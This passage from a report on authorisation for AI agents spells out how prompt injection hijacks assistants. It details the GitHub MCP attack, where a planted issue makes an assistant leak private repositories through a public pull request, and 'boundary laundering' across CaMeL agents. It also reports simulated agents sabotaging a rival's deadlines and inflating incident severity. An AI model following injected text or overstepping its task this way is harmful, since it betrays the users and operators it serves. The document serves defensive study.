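Anyone can file an issue on a public GitHub repository, but only people with permission can read a private repository. In the demonstration, a user has both kinds and has connected an assistant to the whole account. The attack then takes four steps.

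1. The attacker files an issue containing hostile instructions on the user's public repository.
2. The user asks the assistant to look at the open issues there.
3. The assistant reads the issue, follows the instructions, and uses the user's access to read the private repositories.
4. The assistant opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository and includes the private information in it, where anyone can read it.

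The attacker could already read from and write to the public repository, but needed a way to get private material into it. The user's token provided one because it gave access to both the public and private repositories. Willison points out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this one integration meets all three of his conditions for data theft.

Invariant Labs ran the attack on a demonstration account, using Claude Desktop and Claude 4 Opus, which was then very new. The assistant disclosed the names of private projects and the account owner's salary and plan to move to South America. In Rehberger's 2023 attack through Chat with Code, ChatGPT changed private repositories to public. In the Invariant Labs attack, the repositories stayed private, so an owner who checked the repository settings would have found nothing wrong, although the pull request was in plain view.

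According to Invariant Labs, GitHub can't fix this by patching its server, because the server's code works correctly and the problem lies in how an agent combines its permissions. The researchers also say that any agent using the server is vulnerable, whatever its model, but they tested only one application with one model and don't report how often the attack failed. They found the flow with a scanner that their company was offering to customers. A stronger model would change the chance that the assistant follows the instructions in the issue, but it wouldn't limit what the token can access.

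The case also shows that the premise that a hijacked model can use every grant in its session should be narrowed to every grant that the surrounding software will exercise without asking. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so a user who kept that setting and read each request could have stopped the theft. Invariant Labs writes that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports only that the researchers suspect this, and neither source gives a figure.

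Common frameworks for building agents don't confine an agent's calls to its task unless a developer adds checks. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined three popular ones, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and found that it carried out calls outside the agent's task. They inspected the code of the other two and found no built-in limit there either. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, but with the default settings, an agent can do anything its credentials allow.

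Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated an attacker taking over a sub-agent, a helper that does part of the main agent's job, in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. When the main agent passed on its own broad credential, the hijacked helper could perform all 8,100 actions in each of 2,000 trials. When the helper received a credential for its own task only, it could perform 1.5 on average. The size of this gap means little, because the researchers chose the size of the environment and of the tasks, and their company sells a product that narrows credentials. More usefully, they observe that a hijacked helper with a broad credential can do more as the organisation adds to the system, while one with a narrow credential remains limited to its task.

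### Ten integrations, ninety pairs

GitHub supplied both the hostile text and the means of acting on it. When an assistant has several integrations, text from one can also trigger an action in another, as in Rehberger's email attack. With n integrations, the number of ordered pairs in which one supplies text and a different one acts is

n × (n − 1)

which comes to 90 for ten integrations. An eleventh would add 20 more pairs, although the user would see only one more consent screen. If an integration can also turn text against itself, as on GitHub, ten integrations give 100 combinations.

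Most of these combinations are harmless, because an attacker needs a source that outsiders can write to and a target that can take an action useful to the attacker. Suppose, hypothetically, that outsiders can write to three of the ten integrations and that four of the ten can send or change something. Then at most 3 × 4 = 12 combinations matter. Disconnecting one of the three sources would remove four of them, while disconnecting a read-only private archive would remove none, though it would leave less data to steal.

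The figure of 90 is therefore a high upper limit. It still explains why people underestimate what they have agreed to. Each consent screen covers only one service and its permissions, so users don't learn from it that an assistant that could already read a stranger's email can now also edit the company's website. Users may also misjudge which integrations outsiders can write to. Strangers can send invitations to a calendar, for example, even though it looks private. In the Tokyo example the attractions app was hostile, and if developers can be attackers, any of the ten integrations could be a source of attacks.

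Surapani and colleagues describe agents combining tools across organisations, data and trust boundaries, and count limits on aggregation among the main gaps in existing authorisation methods. When services check each request separately, the mail provider can see that the assistant read a message and the web host can see that it edited a page, but neither can tell that the message caused the edit.

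### More tools that make changes

The best data on whether integrations increasingly let models change things comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, used a language model to sort 177,436 public MCP tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and "action" tools that modify something outside the model, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Human reviewers agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

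Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. The overall share rose because people increasingly downloaded the servers that contain action tools, especially ones that control a browser or a whole computer. Of the tools that developers had published, only 36% were action tools, and about half were for reading.

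Downloads are also an imperfect measure of tool use. Stein could match download figures to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and assumed that each installation used every tool on the server once. A server with one reading tool and nine action tools therefore adds mostly to the action share, even if its users only read. About 90% of the downloads were of servers mainly for software and IT work. The data leaves out the ready-made connectors in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which most non-programmers would use to connect their email. The trend is therefore well supported for programmers' agents but much less so for office assistants.

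Browser control may matter more for the blast radius than the overall percentage does. An OAuth grant for a calendar covers only that calendar, but a tool that clicks and types in a browser can act on any site where that browser is logged in, with no scope to limit it. In Stein's data, servers that give access to unrestricted environments such as the web grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved tools that could act.

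Stein also finds that most action tools support work with medium stakes, such as administering computer systems. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools tend to do the less critical parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. Finance is an exception, with more high-stakes tools than this pattern would predict. The number of servers that can make payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment servers don't seem to have grown faster than tools overall.

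Stein's study counts what developers publish and download, not what users have connected, so it can't show whether grants accumulate. The evidence that they do is indirect. Arrakis Security found dormant agents that still held credentials, which suggests that people add grants more readily than they remove them, but the finding doesn't give a rate.

OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications uses the term "excessive agency" for authority that exceeds what its purpose requires, and divides it into three causes. An agent may have functions it doesn't need, permissions that are too broad, or too much freedom to act without approval. The GitHub demonstration had all three. The user wanted to see some issues, but the assistant could also open pull requests and read unrelated private repositories, and it could do both without confirmation if the user had turned confirmation off.

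OWASP's definition of the problem applies whatever made the model misbehave. An injected instruction, a vague request and a plain mistake can all lead to the same damaging call. Stein notes that agents have deleted live databases by mistake. Limiting an integration's reach therefore helps regardless of how common attackers are. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that only needs to summarise email but uses a plugin that can also send it, so a hostile message can make it send mail from the user's account. Read-only access, one of the remedies OWASP suggests, would stop the assistant from sending mail but, as EchoLeak showed, would not prevent every leak.

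### What thieves reached with stolen tokens

Researchers usually demonstrate these attacks only on test accounts, so the best evidence of how far real integrations reach comes from three breaches in 2025 and 2026. In these breaches, the attackers stole tokens and made the requests themselves. As far as the companies and investigators report, nobody tricked a model into misusing its authority.

#### Salesloft Drift

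Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let those companies connect Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned firm Salesloft hired to investigate. Between March and June 2025, an attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth tokens for its customers' integrations.

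Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce systems, then searched it for passwords and access keys. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". Both statements could be true if Salesforce meant small relative to its whole customer base, and the 700 figure isn't a count of confirmed thefts.

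Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The attacker spent several days studying how Cloudflare's Salesforce system was organised and, on 17 August, copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft and Salesforce cut off Drift's access on 20 August and told Cloudflare on 23 August. Once the three-minute export began, a faster response could hardly have interrupted it, and the loss was limited only by what the token could read.

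Cloudflare had connected Drift so that visitors to its website could contact the company, which doesn't obviously require permission to export every support case. The text the attacker stole included 104 Cloudflare access tokens, probably because customers had pasted them in while asking for help. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no suspicious use. The attacker didn't get attachments or reach Cloudflare's own infrastructure. Cloudflare recommends giving outside applications the least access they need.

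In the email part of the breach, the grant itself limited the damage. On 9 August, the attacker used Drift tokens to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues describe as a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Only accounts specifically connected to Drift were exposed, and the attacker couldn't use those tokens to open a colleague's mailbox at the same company.

#### Vercel and Context.ai

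Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. Vercel (2026) traces its April 2026 breach to Context.ai, an outside AI tool that a Vercel employee used. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026), Context.ai says that an intruder in its cloud systems probably took some users' OAuth tokens and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Trend Micro dates the start of the attack to about February, when password-stealing malware infected Context.ai.

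According to Vercel, the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to take over the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved into Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program loads when it runs and often include database passwords and access keys. The attacker could decrypt the variables that customers hadn't marked as sensitive. Vercel reports that this affected a limited subset of its customers, plus a small number it identified later.

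Those customers had never dealt with Context.ai, and Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer either. They were linked because one employee chose to use its tool. Vercel also warned that deleting a project wouldn't remove the danger, because a stolen key still works at the service that issued it.

Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth hoarding problem* (2026) classifies the case as "Confused-deputy token hoarding", but "token hoarding" describes it better than "confused-deputy". The attacker had the token, so they didn't need to mislead Context.ai's software into using it for the wrong party. Arcade reports that the tokens were stored in the systems behind a consumer product that Context.ai had already deprecated. This is some of the more direct evidence that grants accumulate, since the company still held tokens for its users' accounts while it was winding down the product.

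#### Composio

Composio, an integration platform that holds users' tokens for the developers of AI agents, disclosed a breach on 21 May 2026. Kapoor (2026) writes in *The Composio Breach* that the attackers took about 5,241 API keys and 5,001 GitHub OAuth tokens. They began with a stolen OAuth token for one Composio employee's Gmail account, which let them intercept emailed login links. Read access to the inbox would have been enough for this, so permission to read someone's mail can give an attacker access to every service that logs the person in through an emailed link.

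Composio (2026) made its customers replace all their API keys within days and advised them to have their own users revoke connected accounts. One of those customers, the agent company Hyperagent, notified its own customers. Its *Composio Security Incident* (2026) says that the breach affected GitHub tokens belonging to a small number of them, although nobody had broken into Hyperagent.

Composio put the leaked connections at 0.3% of its active ones, according to NHIMG's *Composio breach shows internal automation can become the attack path*. If that percentage refers to the roughly 5,000 GitHub grants, Composio held about 1.7 million active connections. On those figures, a small share of the connections leaked, but one company was holding a large amount of access for others.

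#### How much of this an injected model could reach

A hijacked model usually gives an attacker less access than stolen tokens do, for two reasons. First, the model can make only the calls that its tools offer, while the Drift attacker used Salesforce's bulk export directly. Second, hostile text usually takes over one user's session, while the break-ins at Drift and Composio each exposed the tokens of many customers at once. The figure of 700 organisations is therefore not an estimate of what one malicious email could do.

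The breaches are better evidence about the access granted. Anyone with Drift's token could read Cloudflare's support cases. If a Drift customer's chat agent had tools to search those cases, a visitor who persuaded it to do so might have obtained the same text, but more slowly, one conversation at a time.

### What the calculation leaves out

The 52% chance assumes that attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose all 73 hostile messages are copies of one attack, with a 1% chance that it always works and a 99% chance that it never does. The expected number of successes is still 0.73, but the chance of at least one falls from 52% to 1%, and if one succeeds, all 73 do. Real attacks fall somewhere between these extremes.

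Failures can also be correlated across users because, as Stein notes, many agents run on the same few models and can share a weakness. In a company with 1,000 assistants, the same attack text could work on all of them in one morning. This correlation undermines any claim that a particular user will probably suffer an attack within the year, and it makes the worst case more severe. Limiting what each assistant can access reduces the worst-case damage whether or not failures are correlated.

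The table assumes that every success causes the same loss, L, but actual losses vary widely. Most of the text stolen from Cloudflare was contact details and routine support correspondence, but it also included 104 short strings that could have opened customers' accounts. If a company cut an assistant's access from 10,000 files to 1,000, its expected loss might barely fall if the password list was among the remaining files. People tend to keep the grants they use most, and those often cover the most sensitive material. A tenfold reduction is therefore hard to measure in a real mailbox.

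The strongest practical objection to narrowing permissions is that broad grants make assistants useful. Invariant Labs proposes a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would stop the GitHub attack. The company says this leaves the agent fully functional within its authorised limits, but a developer would need another way to copy a fix between repositories. An assistant that can search only last week's email will fail when the user asks about a contract from March.

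Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one successful attack at full reach costs £50,000. The expected yearly loss is 0.73 × £50,000 = £36,500, and a tenfold cut in reach would save £32,850 of it. The cut is worth making if the user loses less than that in convenience and working time. With a model ten times better at resisting attacks, the same cut saves only £3,285, so broad access becomes easier to justify as models improve. The case for limiting reach is therefore weakest for a user who has a resistant model, modest data and a real need for all of it.

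The case for removing access is strongest when nobody uses it. Removing a website chatbot's permission to export support cases in bulk, or deleting tokens for a product that a company is shutting down, barely affects the user.

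## What limits misuse: checks on each call, narrower grants and user confirmation

The more reliably a model ignores planted instructions, the less a user gains by giving up broad access. Whether narrower access is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how well current models resist attack and what other protection is available when they fail.

### How often attacks succeed on current models

The widest recent comparison is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes how the company tested the model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's results on a test by the security firm Gray Swan that gave attackers up to 15 attempts.

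| Model | Success rate within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic published this comparison, and its own models scored best, so the gap between companies needs independent confirmation. The improvement over time is easier to accept. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the previous model, Opus 4.8, scored 5.5% on the same test.

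A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed in about 38% of cases (1 − 0.969¹⁵), but the measured figure was 20.0%. Attacks seem to succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail in others however often the attacker tries.

Results also depend heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that 31.5% rate for Opus 4.8 controlling a browser. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced it to 0.5%, so most of the protection came from them rather than from the model's training. A developer using the model without them would presumably see a rate closer to 31.5%. VentureBeat also reports that attacks on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model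 worked through a graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

Attacks on Opus 5 then succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. That is a large improvement, but the result is still consistent with about 2.3% of such scenarios being vulnerable.

Measured attack success depends as much on the choice of attacks as on the setting. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks against GPT-5.5 with no extra defence, and none succeeded. In the comparison Anthropic published, attackers succeeded against the same model 20.8% of the time within 15 attempts. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating their result as evidence of general robustness, because their benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks and a determined attacker adapts.

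None of this refutes what David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that language models are "inherently confusable". A success rate of 2.0% makes confusion rarer but doesn't rule it out. David C added that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model, and he warned buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. After seeing the Opus 5 results, Schneier on Security similarly concluded that prevention is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

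Many companies also won't run the most resistant model, because it costs more. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) summarises his own test of how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised action after reading hostile text that presented it as part of the user's task. The average attempt rate was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models, which a company might use for high-volume work, and 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. These rates count attempts in a sandbox where nothing could leak, not successful breaches. Results also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a flagship, never made the attempt, while the cheaper GPT-4o mini always did.

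In separate runs, the wording of the hostile text made a large difference. One small model, Gemma 3 12B, ignored every crude instruction but attempted the forbidden action in 57% of trials when the text made that action sound necessary for the task. A company that tests only obvious attacks could conclude that a vulnerable model is safe.

### What agent frameworks check before running a call

If a model writes a hostile tool call, the next place to stop it is the software that receives the call. Per-call authorisation checks, outside the model, whether a specific call with its specific arguments is allowed. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three toolkits for building agents and found no such check switched on by default.

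LangChain and its companion LangGraph look up the model's chosen tool by name in a list, usually check that the arguments have the right format, and run the tool. LlamaIndex does much the same, and if the model names a tool that doesn't exist, it reports this to the model and doesn't treat it as a security event. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe, lets a developer restrict which kinds of action an agent can take and use a key with limited permissions. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount, customer or payment the model specifies.

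All three therefore control which tools an agent has (Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating), but not how it uses them. A format check will reject an account number with a missing digit but accept an attacker's correctly formatted one.

The finding concerns defaults, and developers can add their own checks or require a person's approval. The audit didn't cover what Stripe's remote servers may do with a request after receiving it. Dantuluri and Sundi independently examined LangGraph, two other frameworks and MCP's authorisation rules, and they say the two audits reached the same conclusion.

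### A changed payout account

Mellafe Zuvic also built a check called ScopeGate and tested it on a merchant's payments agent. The agent has a tool that changes the bank account that receives the merchant's earnings. In the test scenario, hostile text has led the model to write a call that replaces the merchant's account with the attacker's. LangChain's normal process ran the tool, and the account in the simulated payment system changed.

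ScopeGate puts the same call through up to five stages:

1. **Scope.** Has the operator listed this tool? Changing the payout account is on the list, so the call continues.
2. **Authorisation.** Are the restricted arguments among the values the operator permits? The operator has approved one account, the merchant's own. The attacker's account isn't on the list, so ScopeGate refuses the call here and the tool never runs.
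3. **Money ceiling.** For a payment or refund, is the amount a real number between zero and the operator's limit?
4. **Idempotency.** Has trusted software supplied a key that identifies this request, where the operator requires one? The key makes it harder to run the same payment repeatedly.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate refuses any call that hasn't passed every stage, and any call that causes an error.

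No language model takes part in the decision. The operator has to supply the list of approved accounts, and Mellafe Zuvic insists that no model may ever write or update it. If the agent could add accounts, the text that changed the call could also change the list. Hardy's compiler had no equivalent of the second stage.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, such as account names with invisible characters. In a second test, a model acting as the attacker tried for 40 rounds and saw the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, nine malformed calls and two harmless ones, and ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls. In a separate test, ScopeGate accepted all ten legitimate calls, though ten is too few to show how often it would obstruct ordinary work.

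These results need caution because one independent researcher designed the control, wrote the attacks and reported the outcome. Unlike a model, ScopeGate gives the same answer to the same input every time, so the 77 failed attempts show only that those inputs don't get past it. Testing did reveal a hole in an earlier version, which refused amounts greater than the limit. It let through "not a number", a special value computers use for undefined results, because any comparison with that value is false. The current version requires the amount to fall inside the permitted range. Mellafe Zuvic has published the code, so others can look for further mistakes.

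The payout example suits this method unusually well, because a merchant has one correct account and the operator knows it in advance. By contrast, nobody can list every address an email assistant might properly write to. An operator could limit the assistant to the company's own domain, but then it couldn't answer customers.

### When every call is allowed but the result is not

Checks on single calls can also miss harm that builds up over several. Suppose an operator limits refunds to £100 each and trusted software issues a new key for each refund. A hijacked agent could make 50 refunds of £90 to an approved customer, paying out £4,500, and every call would pass. To prevent this, the operator would also need to track and limit the total refunded. Data theft can get past single-call checks too, since reading a private file and posting to a public page may each be permitted even when doing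 both shouldn't be.

Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulated actions among the main problems that existing methods leave unsolved. One partial answer is to prohibit particular combinations, which Noyan proposes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* alongside a maximum set of permissions for each role and a classifier that narrows them for each task. Somebody still has to identify the dangerous combinations, and that could take a long time because even ten integrations form 90 ordered pairs, as the previous section showed.

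A single permitted call can cause harm. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), pairs of agents competed in a simulated security team, each trying to resolve its own incident before a deadline. Each agent was assigned only its own incident but was technically able to alter the other's. In two sets of 40 runs without enforcement, an agent caused its rival to miss a deadline it could have met 15 times in one set and 14 in the other. A check that blocked changes to the rival's incident reduced this to at most one in 40. But an agent could still move ahead in the queue by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which a rule based on incident ownership could not prevent.

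Kanchi emphasises that enforcing an agent's assignment doesn't prevent all harm. The figures also support emphasising how much harm it does prevent, because a simple rule stopped nearly all the missed deadlines. The experiment involved no hostile text, so it doesn't show how well an attacker could exploit the remaining gaps.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Per-call checks accept that the model may be following an attacker and try to catch the harmful calls that result. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, instead aims to keep hostile text away from the model that decides what to do. David C refers designers to CaMeL, which develops Willison's idea of using two models. Rehberger recommended that idea to OpenAI in 2023.

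Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the notes from Monday's meeting and send Julie a summary.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
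3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter records that the summary came from the notes, and carries over any restrictions on who may read them.
5. Before it sends the message, the interpreter checks the call against a security policy. The policy might, for example, prevent private text from going to anyone who isn't allowed to read the original.

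If the notes contain an instruction to email them to a stranger, the second model might write a strange summary, but it can't send anything. The program still contains only one message, to Julie. Outside text can't add steps to the program, a property engineers call control-flow integrity.

Outside text can still affect the details. If the user had asked the assistant to write to whoever the notes named, an attacker who edited the notes could replace the name without adding a step. Only the policy in the last step could stop that message. If the program does one thing when an invoice is overdue and another when it isn't, whoever writes the invoice can influence which branch runs.

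CaMeL also treats the user's own request as trusted. That assumption makes sense when the threat is a hostile email, but control-flow integrity wouldn't stop an employee who asks for everyone's salary. It wouldn't have stopped AgentForger either, since the attacker's text arrived where the employee's request should have been.

### What CaMeL costs and where it fails

AgentDojo is a common test of tool-using agents, with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel software. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks while completing about as many tasks. More recently, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo so that a main agent passes parts of each task to specialised agents, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models.

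| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The two older models at the top account for about 94% of the successes without CaMeL. CaMeL had little to improve for the strongest models on this benchmark, and the loss of usefulness was easier to measure. On AssetOpsBench, another test in which a main agent directs several others, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

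This is much less favourable than "about as many tasks". The benchmarks may explain part of the difference, because tasks that pass through several agents require the planning model to get more right without seeing any results. It has to write a program that handles a tool's output before the output exists, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to give it full descriptions of what each tool returns. Some requests also conflict with CaMeL's design. A user who asks an assistant to work through a to-do list wants text in a document to determine the steps, which CaMeL is built to prevent.

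The remaining 0.2% of attacks all succeeded in the same way. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a main agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. A database agent fetched the records, which included a planted instruction, and the main agent's program put a summary of them in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its planning model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent was running CaMeL correctly, but text that one agent had handled as data reached the next as an instruction. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any agents connected this way will permit it if even one tool returns untrusted text.

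Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts. One contains the instruction, which may not include anything derived from a tool's output. The other contains the data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read. This resembles the parameterised queries used to prevent SQL injection. None of the attacks succeeded against multi-CaMeL, and the share of tasks completed on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points.

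Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without security policies, so the results cover attempts to add steps but provide little evidence about attempts to alter a recipient or an amount. The attacks were also fixed in advance. Wang, Jha and Lin proposed separate contexts for ChatGPT apps with a similar aim, but in their design the main model still reads what each app returns.

### MiniScope: the smallest permission for the task

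A narrower grant limits the damage any of these failures can do. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) argues that agents need this more than older software does, because they chain actions across systems without anyone approving each step. Narrowing a grant is difficult because the user grants permissions once, before anyone knows what the tasks will be.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that requests permissions as tasks require them. The agent starts with no permissions. For each user request, it submits a list of planned calls, and MiniScope works out the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers them. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any new scopes for that operation, for the session or permanently. It keeps the user's real credentials and checks each call against the approved scopes before forwarding it.

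To find the smallest set, MiniScope assigns every scope v a cost, equal to the number of operations it allows, and solves

minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

where xᵥ is 1 if the set includes scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and at least one chosen scope must cover each planned call. A simpler rule, taking the narrowest scope for each call, can go wrong because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, more than one line of scopes covers 24 of the 37 operations.

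An attack that needs a new permission now produces a request the user can see. In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The revised plan needs permission to send and delete, and the user can refuse. But the user has to notice the word "delete", because an ordinary reply would also need permission to send.

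Zhu and colleagues also compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the permissions their advertised functions needed. Six connectors requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and those scopes allowed it to change and delete email although its advertised functions only read email. OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed these settings since December 2025.

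Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't protect against misuse within a scope the user has already granted. If the agent has permission to send email, hostile text can change the recipient without triggering a new permission request.

A more basic objection is that a task may have no single smallest grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the tables in which Microsoft and Google list what each permission allows, then looked for the smallest grant that would cover each task. For 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, at least two grants qualified and neither contained the other. The same was true of 3.2% of tasks built from Google's own groupings.

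One of Xu's examples is reading a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Two scopes would allow this. The first permits 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to data. The second is Google's read-only option but permits 565 operations across 27 services. The first is preferable under a rule that counts operations, such as MiniScope's, but a company more worried about damage than disclosure would choose the second. Xu recommends showing both to whoever approves the grant, which is sensible but gives that person more to read. Xu's tasks come from the structure of the tables rather than records of real agents, so the percentages may not match what users would encounter.

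*MiniScope* and Xu both work with the scopes that services already offer. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) instead proposes PAuth, a system that uses the user's request to derive permission for one particular operation, such as sending a specific report to a specific colleague. In tests on AgentDojo and one other agent, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. If independent tests confirm these results, PAuth would partly provide the link between plain-language requests and enforceable permissions that Surapani and colleagues found missing.

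### Tokens that expire, and tokens that name the user

Short-lived tokens address a different failure by limiting how long a thief can use them. The attacker who copied Cloudflare's support cases exported them in about three minutes, so a one-hour token would not have interrupted the export, although it would have cut short the days of exploration beforehand. A thief who also takes the refresh token can keep obtaining new access tokens, which removes that benefit.

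A holder-bound token works only for a program that can prove it has a matching secret key, so someone who copies the token alone can't use it elsewhere. This could have helped in the Drift, Context.ai and Composio breaches, as long as the attackers didn't get the keys too. When Dantuluri and Sundi tested their own version of this defence, a stolen token worked again once the attacker could also present the victim's identity.

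Neither measure does much to limit confused-deputy misuse, because a hijacked assistant legitimately holds its token and uses it while it is valid.

When an agent uses a service account, an HR database receives the agent's identity but not the employee's. Token exchange addresses this problem. The agent's software sends the employee's token to the authorisation server and receives a new one for the database. The new token can identify both the employee and the agent acting on their behalf, so the database can refuse a request unless both have permission. The server can also give the new token a narrower scope. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes token exchange from two other OAuth extensions, one that restricts a token to a named server and one that attaches structured details of what the token permits.

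Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine such standards against eight requirements for controlling agents and found that no standard met all eight. Token exchange, for example, records who delegated what but doesn't bind the token to its holder. The comparison rests on their own reading of the standards, and their employer sells a product that combines these functions. Still, the gaps they describe follow from what each standard was designed to do.

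### How often users can be asked

Confirmation gives the final decision to a person. Zhu and colleagues describe four common arrangements: applications ask before every call, only before risky calls, once when the user connects a service, or never. Frequent prompts give the user more chances to catch an attack, but they can also lead the user to stop reading them.

Writers on this subject seem to agree that people approve confirmation prompts without reading them, but good measurements are scarce. Zhu and colleagues warn of this habit but measured only how often their system, MiniScope, would ask for confirmation. They simulated three months of Gmail requests from several types of user, and MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of them. A language model generated the requests and played one of the users, so these percentages show how often simulated users would be asked, not whether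 real people would read the prompts.

Users' attention would probably fade because so few prompts would be hostile. If a user makes 500 requests in three months and has to confirm 18% of them, they see 90 prompts, or 360 a year. In the previous section's invented example, the same user would face 0.73 successful injections a year. If each injection caused a single prompt, about one prompt in 490 would be hostile. Someone who approved everything would be right 99.8% of the time, so approving without reading would be a reasonable habit, though still dangerous.

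Better models make this worse in one respect, because users expect attacks less as they become rarer. This is a reason to reserve confirmations for actions that would do serious harm and to handle the rest with automated checks, which don't depend on a user's attention.

### What a confirmation has to show

A useful confirmation prompt shows the call that will run, including the recipient, the amount or the file. The surrounding software should take these details from the call itself, because the attacker's text can also influence a description written by the model. In the Tokyo example, a prompt showing "search for hotels in Osaka" would have given the user a good chance of spotting the change.

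Showing the exact details of a call in a confirmation prompt isn't always enough. Rehberger's email attack sent the stolen summary out inside a web address, and in ShadowLeak the agent encoded the data first. A user who saw the full ShadowLeak address would have seen a meaningless string. The prompt would have to show that the address contained text from the user's mailbox, which requires software that tracks where each value came from, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

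The prompt should also show how long the permission lasts. An employee targeted by AgentForger would have needed to see whether the request was to read a mailbox once or every five minutes.

The user has to give approval outside the chat, because the attacker's text can make the model skip the question or assume consent. Zapier took approvals on its own website in 2023 for this reason, and MCP's consent pages for new clients are based on similar reasoning.

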